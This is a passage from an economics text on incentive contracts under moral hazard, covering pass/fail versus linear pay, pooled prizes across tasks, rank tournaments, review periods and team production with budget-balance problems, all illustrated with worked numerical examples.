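Under straight-line pay, luck always moves the agent's pay a little, even when his score is close to what a working agent should get. The resulting risk falls only in proportion to 1/n. Frick and colleagues illustrate this with normally distributed signals that have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 if the agent works and 0 if he shirks. Effort reduces utility by 0.8, and utility from pay is 1 − e^(−0.1w), so the first-best cost is about 16.1. Straight-line pay adds 12.95/n to that cost. The table compares straight-line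 pay with pass/fail contracts based on the average signal, using figures calculated from the same assumptions.

| Signals | Pass mark 0 | Pass mark 0.5 | Straight-line pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 | 8.6 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 0.0002 | 0.32 | 0.65 |

The lenient mark does better than straight-line pay from the third signal on, but a mark of 0.5, halfway between the two averages, does worse until there are about 14 signals.

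### Where lenient pass marks fail

A lenient test does not distinguish work from shirking well enough when there are very few signals. In the normal example with two signals, a pass mark of 0 adds 10.9 to the cost, while straight-line pay adds 6.5. With one signal, no payment under that pass mark would be large enough to make the agent work.

The principal also has to know the probabilities. Suppose a shirker in the ten-record example actually passes each record with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5. The utility at stake would have to rise from 1.2 to 1.7 with a pass mark of 7, and from 2.7 to 6.0 with a pass mark of 5. The last figure is twice what the agent has to lose. A principal with only a rough idea of how shirkers score should therefore set a stricter mark than the theory recommends.

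A lenient test depends on the threat of a real loss. In the normal example, an agent who falls short has to pay about 6 out of his own pocket. When the floor on pay is so high that the agent earns rent, the size of that rent depends on how likely a shirker is to pass, so the principal also has to guard against shirkers passing. Frick and colleagues show that pass/fail pay still matches the best possible rate here, but the rate is slower and the best test treats the two kinds of error evenly. For normal signals, K falls from 1/2 to 1/8, so the principal needs about four times as many signals for the same precision.

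For a risk-neutral agent with no savings, the strictest pass mark is best. If effort costs 10 and pay cannot fall below zero, a principal with ten records can offer a bonus of 28.8 for a perfect score, which costs her 10.03 on average. Offering a bonus for five or more passes would cost her 26.5 on average.

### When effort can slip by degrees

Frick and colleagues assume that the agent's effort levels are distinct. Suppose instead that the agent with ten records can save a quarter of his effort by letting his chance of passing each one fall from 0.9 to 0.8. With a pass mark of 5, he still passes 99.4 per cent of the time. He loses less than 0.02 in expected utility and saves 0.25, so he reduces his effort. To deter this smaller reduction, the principal has to distinguish a pass rate of 0.8 from one of 0.9. The divergence between them is only 0.044, so she needs between eleven and twelve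 times as many records as before.

When effort can vary continuously, there is always a smaller lapse to worry about. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, analyse this case for people whom companies pay to say which of two chatbot answers is better. An annotator decides what share of the comparisons to consider carefully and flips a coin for the rest. There is no correct answer to check against, since careful people can prefer different answers. The company therefore gives him some of the comparisons twice and counts how often he agrees with himself. (Someone who always picks the longer answer would also pass this check, but the model leaves out shortcuts of that kind.)

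Liu and colleagues prove that with n repeated comparisons and a risk-averse annotator, the gap to the first-best shrinks at a rate of 1/n under straight-line pay, the fastest rate any contract can achieve, but only at 1/√(n log n) under pass/fail pay. This reverses the ranking of the two simple contracts. To halve the gap, a company has to double the number of comparisons under straight-line pay and almost quadruple it under pass/fail pay.

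The proof works out how much care the annotator will take. A little more care raises his pay only if his score would otherwise have fallen just below the pass mark, so his incentive to take more care is strongest when his expected score is near the mark and fades within about 1/√n on either side. If his expected score is well above the mark, he gains by taking less care, and he cuts back until the lost chance of the bonus balances the effort saved. This happens about √(log n/n) above the mark, where he still misses the bonus with probability about 1/√(n log n). The company has to compensate him for that risk. A more lenient mark would not help, because he would cut back further and end up just as close to it.

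Both rates describe what happens as n grows and omit constant factors, so they do not determine which contract is cheaper for a given number of checks. They also depend on risk aversion, since the gap would be zero if the annotator were risk-neutral and could accept negative payments.

### Other reasons for straight-line pay

In Holmström and Milgrom's 1987 model, where the agent adjusts his effort as he goes, the principal can also compress the record. The agent's past gains and losses do not affect how he feels about new risks, so the principal faces the same problem every day and the best incentive never changes. The agent's pay then depends only on his total output, and the principal can discard the daily record without losing anything.

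Frick and colleagues also consider an agent who can change his effort T times. Pass/fail pay still closes the gap as fast as any other contract, but the agent has to pass a separate test for each stage to receive the high wage, and the rate falls to K/T. The result no longer holds if he can adjust as often as new signals arrive.

Gabriel Carroll showed in 2015 that paying the agent a fixed share of output gives the principal the highest guaranteed average profit when she knows only some of the things he could do. Suppose she knows of one method that produces 100 on average and costs him 25 in effort, and she offers him half of the output. That method earns him 50 − 25 = 25, so he will switch to another only if it also earns him at least 25. His half of the output must then average at least 25, and so must hers. This holds whatever other methods he has, and no other contract could guarantee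 her more. A bonus for reaching a target does not tie her earnings to his in this way, because he may find a low-effort method that reaches the target and produces nothing more.

The guarantee is small compared with the surplus of 75 that the known method would produce. If the principal is fairly sure she knows all of the agent's options, she can do better by writing a contract for those options.

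Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, considers a principal who knows the average output at each level of effort but not how output varies around it. Suppose that output lies between 0 and 100 and averages 60 if the agent works and 20 if he shirks, and that effort costs him 10. A commission of 0.25 per unit makes him willing to work whatever the distribution, because his expected pay depends only on average output. A bonus for producing at least 50 may instead encourage shirking. For example, if work usually produces 45 and occasionally 100, while shirking produces 50 two times in five and otherwise nothing, the averages are still 60 and 20, but the agent earns the bonus more often by shirking.

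Zuo proves that for any contract with nonnegative payments, some straight-line contract has an equal or better worst case. The proof is easy when there is only one measure of output. The principal draws a straight line between the original contract's payments for the lowest and highest possible outputs. If output takes only those two values, the two contracts always pay the same. The straight-line contract performs as well under every other distribution as under this one, so the original contract's worst case cannot be better. Zuo's contribution is to extend this result to an agent with several tasks, each with its own measure.

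The argument requires a risk-neutral agent, because a risk-averse one would care about the variation in his commission. The principal must also be willing to judge contracts by their worst case. An employer with years of sales data knows much more than the averages, and would lose some of the value of that knowledge by ignoring it.

The two sides of the debate mostly disagree about what the agent can do and what the principal knows:

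| Result | Agent's choices | Principal's knowledge | Agent's attitude to risk | Simple contract that performs best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | A few distinct effort levels, rarely adjusted | All probabilities | Averse | Lenient pass/fail |
| Liu and colleagues | Any level of effort, chosen once | All probabilities | Averse | Straight-line |
| Holmström and Milgrom (1987) | Any level of effort, adjusted continually | All probabilities | Averse, whatever his past earnings | Straight-line |
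| Carroll (2015) | Possibly more than the principal knows of | Some of the agent's options | Neutral | Straight-line |
| Zuo | Any level of effort, chosen once | Only average results | Neutral | Straight-line |

When the principal has many observations, pass/fail pay therefore suits duties that an agent either performs or neglects, such as a night guard's rounds. Straight-line pay suits work that can be done a little better or a little worse. Georgiadis and Szentes also derive pass/fail pay, but from a model in which the principal decides when to stop collecting evidence.

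### Grading two workers together

A principal with several workers can also reduce processing by grading them as a group. Suppose two workers do unconnected jobs, so neither one's record has any information about the other's effort. By the informativeness principle, each worker's pay should depend only on his own record. But rating each worker "good" or "poor" produces four possible combinations, and a principal who can use only two grades for the pair has to divide the possible pairs of scores with a single line.

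Li and Yang show that this line creates either a team or a tournament. In a team, both workers get a bonus if their combined score is high enough, so a high score for one can make up for a low score for the other. In a tournament, the grade records only which worker did better, allowing for any handicap. If the cost of processing depends on the number of grades and is high enough, a single grade for the pair is cheaper overall than separate ratings. Li and Yang note that Alchian and Demsetz in 1972, and Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen in 1981, argued for group schemes where individual evaluation is too expensive.

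If both workers are like the agent in Li and Yang's square-root example, the total wage bill is 54c² under separate ratings with two grades each. It rises to about 114c² under a team bonus with the best cutoff and to 144c² under a tournament without a handicap. To be worthwhile, group evaluation would therefore have to save more on processing than the entire wage bill under individual ratings. Bloom and Van Reenen found that group evaluation was more common among firms with less access to information technology, as the model predicts, but processing costs of this size seem unlikely to be the whole explanation.

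### Ranks and fixed prize pools

A ranking discards how well each worker did and keeps only the order. In some settings this loses little, as when a supervisor can tell which of two reports is better but not how good either is. Ranking also removes the effect of luck that affects everyone, such as a cold spring for ice-cream sellers. Lazear and Rosen showed that with risk-neutral workers, prizes based on rank can induce the same effort as pay based on each worker's own output.

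The best argument for ranks may be that they help when workers do not trust the principal to report their performance honestly. Suppose that each of two risk-neutral workers passes with probability 0.9 if he exerts effort, which costs him 10, and 0.5 if he does not, and that only the principal sees the results. If she promises each a bonus of 25 for a pass and both exert effort, she can claim that both failed and save 45 on average. Because the workers expect this, they shirk.

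She can instead commit to paying a prize of 50 to whichever worker did better, and toss a coin if they did equally well. If both work, each wins half the time. A worker who shirks while the other works wins outright with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and ties with probability 0.5, so he wins 30 per cent of the time. Working raises his chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and 20 per cent of 50 is 10, just enough to cover the effort. The principal pays 50 whatever she reports, so she gains nothing by lying about how well the two did. The workers need to prove to a court only whether she paid out the 50, which payroll records can show, and not how well they performed.

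This promise costs her 25 per worker instead of 22.5. The difference nearly disappears in a larger group if she divides a fixed pool equally among everyone who passes (or among everyone, if nobody does). With three workers, the pool has to be 68.2, or 22.7 per worker. With ten, it has to be 225, or 22.5 per worker, the same as an honest employer would pay in individual bonuses. Risk-averse workers would want a little more, because each worker's share depends on how many of the others pass.

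A fixed pool removes the employer's reason to mark everyone down, but she can still give the money to her favourites or sell the top grade for a bribe. The workers may also sabotage one another or agree not to try hard. If both workers in the example shirk, each still wins half the time and collects 25 on average.

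## Making one payment depend on many tasks

A fixed prize pool ties together the pay of several workers, but a principal can also tie together one worker's pay for several tasks. When pay cannot fall below zero, this can remove nearly all of the worker's rent.

### One prize for several tasks

Suppose the risk-neutral worker in the pass–fail job, whose effort costs 10 and raises his chance of a pass from 0.5 to 0.9, now has n such tasks with independent results. Instead of a bonus for each pass, the principal pays him a single prize P only if he passes all of them.

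If he works on every task, he wins with probability 0.9ⁿ and spends 10n on effort. If he shirks on every task, he wins with probability 0.5ⁿ. He prefers working on every task to shirking on every task if P(0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ) is at least 10n.

He could also shirk on only some of the tasks. Each shirked task saves him 10 and multiplies his chance of the prize by 5/9, so the first reduces his expected pay the most and each further one reduces it by less. If he shirks at all, he therefore does best to shirk on every task, and the principal only has to deter that. The smallest prize that does so is 10n/(0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ), which makes expected pay per task 10/(1 − (5/9)ⁿ).

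| Tasks | Prize | Chance of winning if he works | Expected pay per task | Total rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 90% | 22.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 35.7 | 81% | 14.5 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 89.4 | 59% | 10.6 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 288 | 35% | 10.03 | 0.28 |

A worker paid a separate bonus for each task keeps what he earns on the others when he shirks on one, so the principal has to pay a rent on each task. A single prize lets the same rent deter shirking on every task, because he risks the whole prize each time he shirks. In the two-task case, shirking on either task cuts his chance of winning from 81 to 45 per cent, which lowers his expected pay by 12.9 and saves him only 10 in effort. The ten-image jobs of Bohren and Kravitz were cheap for the same reason, and their formula has 1/2 in place of 5/9.

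Pooling can also make effort worth paying for when it otherwise would not be. When each task was paid separately, a principal who valued each pass at 50 let the agent shirk, because effort added 20 to her expected product and cost her 22.5. With two tasks under one prize, effort costs her 14.5 per task, so she pays for it, and the surplus per task rises from 25 to the first-best 35.

The saving depends on one person doing both tasks. If two workers did one task each and were paid only when both tasks passed, each worker's prize would have to be 27.8, and each worker's expected pay would still be 22.5. *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (2024) describes an early version of this point, made by Diamond in 1984. An entrepreneur with two independent projects can raise more money than two entrepreneurs with one each, because income from a successful project serves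 as collateral, repaying investors when the other fails. The advantage disappears if separate employees monitor the projects.

Laux (2001), in *Limited-Liability and Incentive Contracting with Multiple Projects*, derived the general result for a risk-neutral manager and concluded that incentive problems are themselves a reason to put several projects under one person. He also noted that managers may end up overloaded. Suppose a second task tires the worker, so that its effort costs him 14 instead of 10. Two workers with one task each would cost the principal 45 in expected pay, while one worker with both tasks and a prize of 42.9 would cost her 34.7. Giving him both tasks saves her 10.3 but wastes 4 in extra effort.

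### How many passes to require

A worker who puts full effort into ten tasks under the all-or-nothing rule is still paid nothing 65 per cent of the time. The principal also needs 288 in cash to cover a scheme that costs her 100 on average. Bougheas and Wang (2021), in *A Theory of Outside Equity*, cite work from 2013 showing that pooling can be too expensive for a principal who is short of funds.

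She can instead require fewer passes. The table compares three rules for ten tasks, first for the risk-neutral worker and then for a risk-averse one. The risk-averse worker gets utility √w from total pay of w and loses 1 in utility for each task he works on. If effort were verifiable, she would pay either worker 10 per task.

| Passes needed for the prize | Chance of winning if he works | Prize, risk-neutral | Pay per task, risk-neutral | Prize, risk-averse | Pay per task, risk-averse |
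|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 288 | 10.03 | 827 | 28.8 |
| 9 | 74% | 138 | 10.15 | 190 | 14.0 |
| 8 | 93% | 145 | 13.5 | 211 | 19.6 |

Forgiving one failure adds almost nothing to the principal's cost if the worker is risk-neutral and halves it if he is risk-averse. Forgiving two is worse because the worker can then skip a task fairly safely. If he needs eight passes out of ten, skipping one task lowers his chance of the prize only from 93 to 86 per cent, so the principal has to offer a larger prize to deter him. Lenient pass marks did well when many records reflected a single decision to work or shirk, but here the worker makes ten decisions, one for each task.

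The cheapest rule for the risk-averse worker pays 144 for ten passes, 138 for nine, 87 for eight and nothing for fewer, and it costs 12.0 per task. The nine-pass rule is simpler but costs 2 more per task.

### Reviewing a long stretch of work at once

The tasks can also be the same job repeated each day. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, studied a risk-averse worker who chooses each day how likely he is to succeed. The principal pays him a constant wage for R days and then counts his successes. If he has met a quota, a new review period starts. If not, they first go through a penalty phase under the poor terms they would have agreed to for a single day. No court has to enforce this, because if the principal stops paying the wage, the worker responds by doing only what suits him for a while.

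The quota is the number of successes expected from a diligent worker, less a margin for bad luck. Over R days, random variation in the total grows roughly with the square root of R, so Radner lets the margin grow a little faster than that but more slowly than R. Suppose a diligent worker succeeds nine days in ten and the margin is half of R^(2/3). He then needs 80 successes over 100 days and 8,768 over 10,000 days. He almost never misses either quota, but the margin shrinks from 12 per cent of the expected successes to under 3 per cent, which leaves less room for shirking. Radner proved that if both parties are patient enough, meaning that they value future gains almost as much as present ones, some equilibrium of this kind comes as close as they like to the first-best.

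Rasmusen remarks that this in a sense begs the question, since over a long enough run the principal can work out the worker's effort. The scheme is also imperfect for any fixed degree of patience. Like a salesperson with a monthly target, the worker may coast or give up before the period ends. Radner suggests sharing the proceeds of extra successes with the worker, and making the penalty phase longer the further the worker falls short. Radner did not know whether these changes would achieve the second-best. Cho (1995), in *On the complexity of repeated principal agent games*, found that a simple rule, a single threshold on a linear score, is enough to recover virtually all of the outcomes open to fully patient parties, even when the agent has several projects.

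It helps to withhold information from the worker between reviews. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, studied partners who see only imperfect signals of one another's behaviour. When the interest rate is low, reporting information sooner makes it harder for these partners to cooperate, whereas with perfect monitoring it would be equivalent to lowering the interest rate and would help them cooperate.

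*Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations* (Fuchs 2005) shows why this can help, using a model where only the principal sees how well the work turned out. As with fines after a failed check, she must not keep what the worker loses, or she would always report a failure. Some baseball teams, for example, give their players' fines to charity. The aim is to minimize the money that the principal and worker lose between them.

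In the pass–fail job, a single task needs a fine of 25 for failing. A diligent worker fails one time in ten, so the average loss is 2.5. With two tasks, the best contract fines him only if he fails both. Shirking on one task raises the chance of two failures from 1 to 5 per cent, so the fine has to be 250, and the average loss for both tasks together is still 2.5. With three tasks the fine is 2,500 and the average loss is the same. Fuchs proves that this total does not depend on the number of periods. The principal should therefore wait until the end and evaluate everything at once, which means paying the cost of incentives only once.

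This arrangement fails if the worker learns his results before finishing all the tasks. After succeeding on the first of two tasks, he knows he can no longer be fined 250, so he shirks on the second. Fuchs proves that when the parties do not discount the future, any informative message makes the best contract unworkable.

Few workers can afford to lose 2,500, but an employer can threaten dismissal instead. Suppose that a month's work is worth 35 more than the effort it takes, that shirking produces nothing, and that both parties discount the future by 1 per cent a month. The employer pays a wage equal to the expected value of the work, so she neither gains nor loses by dismissing anyone. If she reviews the worker monthly, mistaken dismissals waste 7.1 per cent of the first-best surplus, however patient they both are. If she reviews him quarterly and dismisses him with a probability of about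 three-quarters when all three months were bad, the waste falls to 2.4 per cent. A four-month review would not work, because four bad months in a row are so rare that the job would have to be worth about 26,000 to the worker for the threat to deter shirking, and it is worth less than 3,500.

A quarterly review that ignores earlier quarters is still not quite the best she can do, because older results also contain evidence. Fuchs shows that the best contract can be a constant wage with no bonuses and no feedback until dismissal, with the decision to dismiss depending on the whole record. He notes that this fits a 1994 finding that only 5 per cent of workers reported being on commission or piece rates. That finding would be equally consistent with output being hard to measure in most jobs.

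The gain from long reviews is limited. *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2025) compares schemes based on privately held signals, including review strategies, with schemes in which everyone sees the signals as they arrive. If the signals distinguish well enough between different parties' deviations, the loss shrinks at the same rate under both kinds of scheme as the parties become more patient, so the gain from secrecy is small. The gain in Fuchs's model is large because the principal can punish only by destroying value.

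Longer relationships can make incentives harder to provide. In the model in *The Curse of Long Horizons* (Bhaskar and Mailath, 2018), neither side knows at first how difficult the job is, and the principal can commit to only one period's pay at a time. If the worker shirks and fails, the principal thinks the job is harder than it is and offers him better terms later. The longer the relationship, the stronger the incentives she needs to offset this gain from shirking.

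### What goes wrong with pooled pay

The most common problem is probably that the worker finds out too early that he has lost the prize. Under the ten-task prize of 288, a worker who sees each result as it comes works until his first failure and then stops, so on average he works on only 6.5 of the ten tasks. The principal can recognise this problem when the pass rate drops from 90 to 50 per cent after the first failure in each batch. To keep him working, the principal can hold back all the results until the end or still pay the prize after one failure.

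Some of the drop in effort after a failure may be deliberate. In *Repeated Moral Hazard, Limited Liability, and Renegotiation*, Ohlendorf and Schmitz found that with two periods and a worker who has no wealth, effort is higher after a success than after a failure, because the prospect of better second-period incentives after a success also motivates effort in the first period.

Holding back results does not help if the worker can see that a task is hopeless. Suppose that after accepting two tasks and a prize of 35.7, he discovers that one of them will pass only one time in ten whatever he does. Working on the other raises his chance of the prize by 4 percentage points, which is worth 1.4 to him and costs him 10, so he drops both. Bougheas and Wang built their model around this case. If the principal wants him to keep working on the good task, she must also pay something for a single success.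 When a hopeless task is very unlikely to succeed, the best scheme pays in proportion to the number of successes, which gives up the saving from pooling. They also found that if hopeless tasks are either very rare or very common, she should keep the all-or-nothing prize, because pairs with one good and one hopeless task are then rare and providing for them costs too much.

Pooling also relies on independent errors in the record. Suppose one batch in ten goes to a reviewer who passes everything. A worker who shirks on all ten tasks then wins the prize at least a tenth of the time, and the expected pay needed to deter shirking rises from 10.03 to 13.2 per task. With twenty tasks it rises to 19.1, because the lenient reviewer still passes every shirker and a diligent worker rarely gets a perfect score from anyone else. Shared errors show up as too many batches with extreme results. If errors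 were independent, a shirker would get ten out of ten about once in a thousand batches, but here he gets it once in ten.

The remedy is to split each batch among reviewers. If a different reviewer marked each task, and one reviewer in ten were lenient, the cost would fall to 10.07. Spreading the work over time similarly helps with luck that lasts a day or a week, but not with luck that lasts as long as the relationship. Radner warns that his analysis would fail if the worker observed such lasting luck at the start.

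When tasks differ in difficulty, the worker may do only the easy ones. Suppose the effort costs him 5 on one task and 35 on another, with the usual chances of passing. A prize of 71.4 is enough to make him choose both tasks over neither. But he gains 17.9 by doing both and 27.1 by doing only the easy one, so he skips the hard one. He then passes easy tasks at the normal rate and hard tasks about half as often as expected.

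A pass rate of 50 per cent on hard tasks, where the principal expected 90, is a sign that the prize is too small. Raising it to 97.2 makes the agent do both tasks, and expected pay is then 78.75, still less than the 90 that separate bonuses would cost. If the principal has two easy tasks and two hard ones, and each prize can cover only two tasks, she should pair the easy tasks together and the hard tasks together. This costs 115.7 in total, compared with 157.5 for two mixed pairs.

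Bond and Gomes (2009), in *Multitask principal-agent problems*, studied a manager who oversees several projects and found that the best schemes are generally "fragile", meaning that a small change in circumstances can make effort collapse. Suppose the principal sets both the separate bonuses and the ten-task prize 20 per cent above the minimum, and the work then becomes slightly harder, so that a diligent worker passes 88 per cent of the time instead of 90. With separate bonuses of 30, he keeps working. With a prize of 345, his expected winnings from working on everything fall to 96, less than the 100 his effort costs him, and he gives up on all ten tasks. Doubling the minimum prize would keep him working until his pass rate fell to about 84 per cent, and would cost the principal about 20 per task, still less than separate bonuses.

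Finally, a large prize gives the principal a strong incentive to lie. If only she sees the results, she can save 288 by reporting one failure in a perfect batch, compared with 25 under separate bonuses. A diligent worker who is graded honestly has no failures in 35 per cent of batches and exactly one in 39 per cent, so a worker who keeps missing the prize by one task has grounds for suspicion. Fuchs discusses several remedies besides giving the money to charity, including a tournament with a fixed prize, described earlier, and grading by a supervisor on a fixed salary. The supervisor gains nothing by marking people down, but the principal must pay her salary, and either side may try to bribe her.

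Fuchs also gives an example in which the worker keeps the principal honest. He occasionally and secretly works so hard that success is certain. The contract has both of them announce what they know at the same time, so if she reports a failure on one of those occasions, the mismatch shows that she lied and she is penalised. The extra effort is wasteful in itself, so he makes it only one time in nine. In the example, the first-best surplus is 3.75, and this arrangement achieves 3.33, compared with 2.5 for a contract that reviews the worker every period and sometimes dismisses him after a failure.

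## Paying a group when only its total output is seen

The pooled payments in the previous section relied on a separate result for each task, but when several people produce one thing together, there may be only a joint result. Four friends pushing a stalled van can all see how far it has moved, but not who pushed hard. *Efficiency and Stability in Partnerships* (Legros, 1989) gives law firms, medical group practices, worker cooperatives and joint research projects as examples of organisations whose members both do the work and divide the proceeds.

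### Why dividing the whole output fails

In this example, four risk-neutral partners produce an output equal to the sum of their efforts, with no randomness. An effort of e costs a partner e²/2, so the marginal cost of effort is e. Each extra unit of effort adds one unit of output, so total surplus is highest when each partner's effort is 1. Output is then 4, the total cost of effort is 2, and the first-best surplus is 2.

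If the partners split the output equally, each gets only a quarter of what he adds, so he chooses an effort of 0.25. Output falls to 1 and the surplus to 0.875. Adding partners would not raise output, because each of n equal partners makes an effort of 1/n. Together they produce 1, as much as one person working for himself.

Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved that if output rises smoothly with each member's effort, no balanced rule (one that pays out exactly what the group produces) makes first-best effort an equilibrium. If all members exert first-best effort under such a rule, at least one gains by changing only his own effort.

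For rules without sudden jumps in pay, the reason is simple. Each partner will choose an effort of 1 only if he gets back a full unit for each unit he adds. Four partners would then have to receive four units for every unit produced. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, points out that this argument does not cover rules with jumps, such as a bonus for reaching a target, and gives a full proof that does. In the example, it runs as follows:

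1. Suppose that everyone intends to make an effort of 1, and one partner cuts his effort to 0.9. Output falls to 3.9, and he saves 0.5 − 0.9²/2 = 0.095.
2. To deter him, the rule must pay him at least 0.095 less when output is 3.9 than when it is 4.
3. Any of the four could have caused the shortfall, and the total does not show who did. The rule must therefore pay every partner at least 0.095 less, a total cut of at least 0.38.
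4. Output has fallen by only 0.1. A rule that pays out everything can cut total pay by only 0.1, so it cannot deter all four.

The same calculation applies at lower levels of effort. Under a balanced rule, if all four partners do some work and none of them chooses effort at random, their efforts cannot add up to more than 1. Equal shares are then the best they can do, with a surplus of 0.875.

Holmström's result requires output to be smooth in effort. Suppose instead that output is four times the smallest effort, as when a convoy moves at the speed of its slowest truck. Under equal shares, a partner who cuts his effort from 1 to 0.9 loses 0.1 in pay and saves only 0.095, so the partners can sustain the first-best. (They can also get stuck at any lower level that they all match.)

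Balanced rules can also work when partners choose among a few distinct levels of effort. Legros considers two partners who each either work, at a cost of 1, or shirk. Output is 0 if both shirk, 1 if one works and π if both work. Having both work is worthwhile if π is at least 2. To deter shirking, each partner's pay must fall by at least 1 when output drops from π to 1. Under a balanced rule these two cuts add up to π − 1, so no such rule gets both to work unless π is at least 3.

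If one partner's shirking would lower output by 10 and the other's by 11, the total would reveal who shirked, and the rule could give his share to his colleague. Legros and Matthews (1992), in *Efficient and Nearly Efficient Partnerships*, found that almost all partnerships with a finite number of effort levels can reach the first-best, since different partners' shirking would rarely lower output by exactly the same amount. This requires that output be measured precisely and not depend on luck, because a little random variation would hide the difference between 10 and 11.

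### An outsider who keeps what the group forfeits

Holmström's own solution is to give up budget balance. Each partner gets 1 if output reaches 4 and nothing otherwise, and an outsider keeps whatever the partners forfeit. A partner who expects the others to make an effort of 1 gains 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 by doing the same. If he does any less, he is paid nothing and cannot gain more than zero. Everyone therefore makes an effort of 1, the outsider gets nothing, and the surplus is 2.

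It is also an equilibrium for nobody to work, because a partner working alone would need an effort of 4, at a cost of 8, to earn 1. In a third equilibrium, three partners each make an effort of 1.33, at a cost of 0.89, while the fourth does nothing and still earns 1. The next section covers ways of removing such equilibria.

The outsider makes the threat believable. Without her, the partners would have to throw away an output of 3.9 after a small lapse, and they would all rather share it. An outsider with a legal claim to the 3.9 gains by enforcing the contract. Holmström concluded that firms in which ownership and labour are partly separate have an advantage over partnerships, because an owner can run schemes that do not balance the budget.

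But the outsider also gains when the group fails, as Mukesh Eswaran and Ashok Kotwal objected in 1984. In the example, she could secretly pay one partner 1 to stay at home. He would gain 1 instead of 0.5, and she would keep the output of 3, gaining 2 after paying him. The other three would each lose the 0.5 that their effort cost them.

A milder penalty reduces this temptation but cannot remove it. As the proof showed, total pay must fall by at least 0.38 when output falls by 0.1, so at least the remaining 0.28 must go to someone outside the group or be wasted. The best outsider is therefore someone with no influence over the work. Legros mentions a charity as a possibility. The partners would still have to report their output to the charity honestly, and they would share an interest in misreporting it.

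### Luck and the size of the group

The scheme can still work when luck has a small effect on output. Suppose output equals total effort plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outsider can pay each partner 0.30 whatever happens and a further 0.83 if output reaches 3.8. Each partner still does best to make an effort of 1 if the others do. They reach the target 84 per cent of the time, and the outsider breaks even on average. As long as everyone is risk-neutral, the partners get the whole first-best surplus. The outsider now has an even stronger reason to want the partners to miss the target, because she loses 0.47 on average when they reach it and gains 2.48 when they miss it.

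Punishing a group for bad luck is wasteful if, for example, the workers are risk-averse or the punishment is dismissal. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, showed that this waste increases with the size of the group. In their model, the employer tests statistically whether everyone worked, using only a total that includes each worker's good or bad luck. One shirker lowers the total by the same amount in a group of any size, but the total varies more by chance in a larger group, so the shirking is harder to detect. To keep the same chance of catching it, the employer must therefore mistakenly punish a larger group more often.

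Suppose that effort costs each worker 10, that a shirker produces 1 unit less on average, and that each worker's output varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. Pay cannot fall below zero. The employer pays everyone a bonus unless total output is more than 1 unit below the average for a group in which everyone works, so a group with one shirker misses the bonus half the time.

| Workers in the group | Chance of missing the bonus if all work | Bonus needed | Expected pay per worker |
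|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 21.0 | 20.5 |
| 4 | 16% | 29.3 | 24.6 |
| 16 | 31% | 52.2 | 36.1 |
| 100 | 42% | 126 | 73.1 |

A stricter or more lenient target would change the figures but not the ranking. Rasmusen and Zenger extend the result to contracts with several pay levels, which can approximate almost any pay schedule. Their explanation for why a large firm does not divide itself into small teams is that one department's output usually depends on the work of others, so there is no separate total to reward.

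The theory predicts that small firms will tie pay to results, while large firms will pay fixed wages and rely more on supervision and on visible qualities such as seniority. In a 1979 survey of US workers, salaried and other non-hourly staff in firms with fewer than 25 employees worked 2.4 hours a week more than those in firms with at least 1,000. An extra year with the same employer also raised pay slightly more in large firms. Both findings fit the theory, but neither is strong evidence for it. Hourly workers, whose time employers can measure directly, also worked 0.85 hours longer in the smallest firms, which the theory does not explain. Respondents also reported their own hours, which measure how long they worked rather than how hard.

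### A monitor who keeps the surplus

Ten years before Holmström's article, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz gave a different reason why a group needs an owner. In their account, someone has to watch the members and pay each according to his contribution. This monitor keeps whatever is left after paying everyone else, so that she has a reason not to shirk as well.

In the four-partner example, suppose the monitor can observe each partner's effort at a cost of 0.1 per partner. She pays each partner 0.5 for an effort of 1, spends 0.4 on monitoring, and keeps 1.6. She loses one unit for every unit of lost output, so she wants the group to succeed. Holmström's outsider sees only total output and spends nothing on monitoring, but profits when the group fails.

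Monitoring beats equal shares in the example as long as it costs less than 0.28 per partner. However, the monitor must judge each partner honestly as well as carefully, since she could keep more by accusing someone who worked. As an earlier section explained, a firm that can profit from a false accusation may not be able to win workers' trust.

Legros pointed out that partnerships such as law firms survive even though their members generally share all the profit among themselves, which is a difficulty for both Alchian and Demsetz's theory and Holmström's.

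### A partner in place of the outsider

Legros suggests that partners could take turns managing, so that the current manager can collect the penalties. In the example, suppose one partner does nothing and the other three each make an effort of 1. If output reaches 3, each worker gets 0.875 and the idle partner gets 0.375. If it falls short, the idle partner gets everything. A worker gains 0.375 by working and nothing by shirking. The idle partner already does nothing, so the rule does not need to deter him from shirking.

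This rule always pays out exactly what the group produces and yields a surplus of 1.5, compared with 0.875 under equal shares. All four partners are better off, even before they take turns. The remaining loss of 0.5 is the surplus the fourth partner would have added by working.

Legros and Matthews found a way to recover nearly all of that loss. They proved that in many partnerships with smooth output, a balanced rule can come as close to the first-best as the partners like, provided that one partner occasionally shirks on purpose. One such rule for the four partners, constructed here as an illustration, works as follows:

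- Three partners always make an effort of 1. The fourth usually does too, but sometimes he secretly does nothing, so output is either 4 or 3.
- If output is between 3 and 4, the fourth partner could have caused the shortfall alone. He gets 0.5 plus the cost of whatever effort would explain the output, which comes to 1 when output is 4 and 0.5 when it is 3. He therefore gains 0.5 however hard he works and is willing to shirk now and then. The others share the rest equally.
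- If output is below 3, the fourth partner cannot have caused the shortfall alone. The other three pay him a fine, and he also keeps the output.

A worker who slacks off a little usually avoids the fine, because output is still between 3 and 4. He pays it only if the fourth partner does nothing that day. The rarer those days are, the larger the fine must be.

| How often the fourth partner shirks | Surplus | Fine on each of the others if output is below 3 |
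|---|---|---|
| 52% | 1.74 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.95 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 1.995 | 36.8 |
| 0.1% | 1.9995 | 374 |

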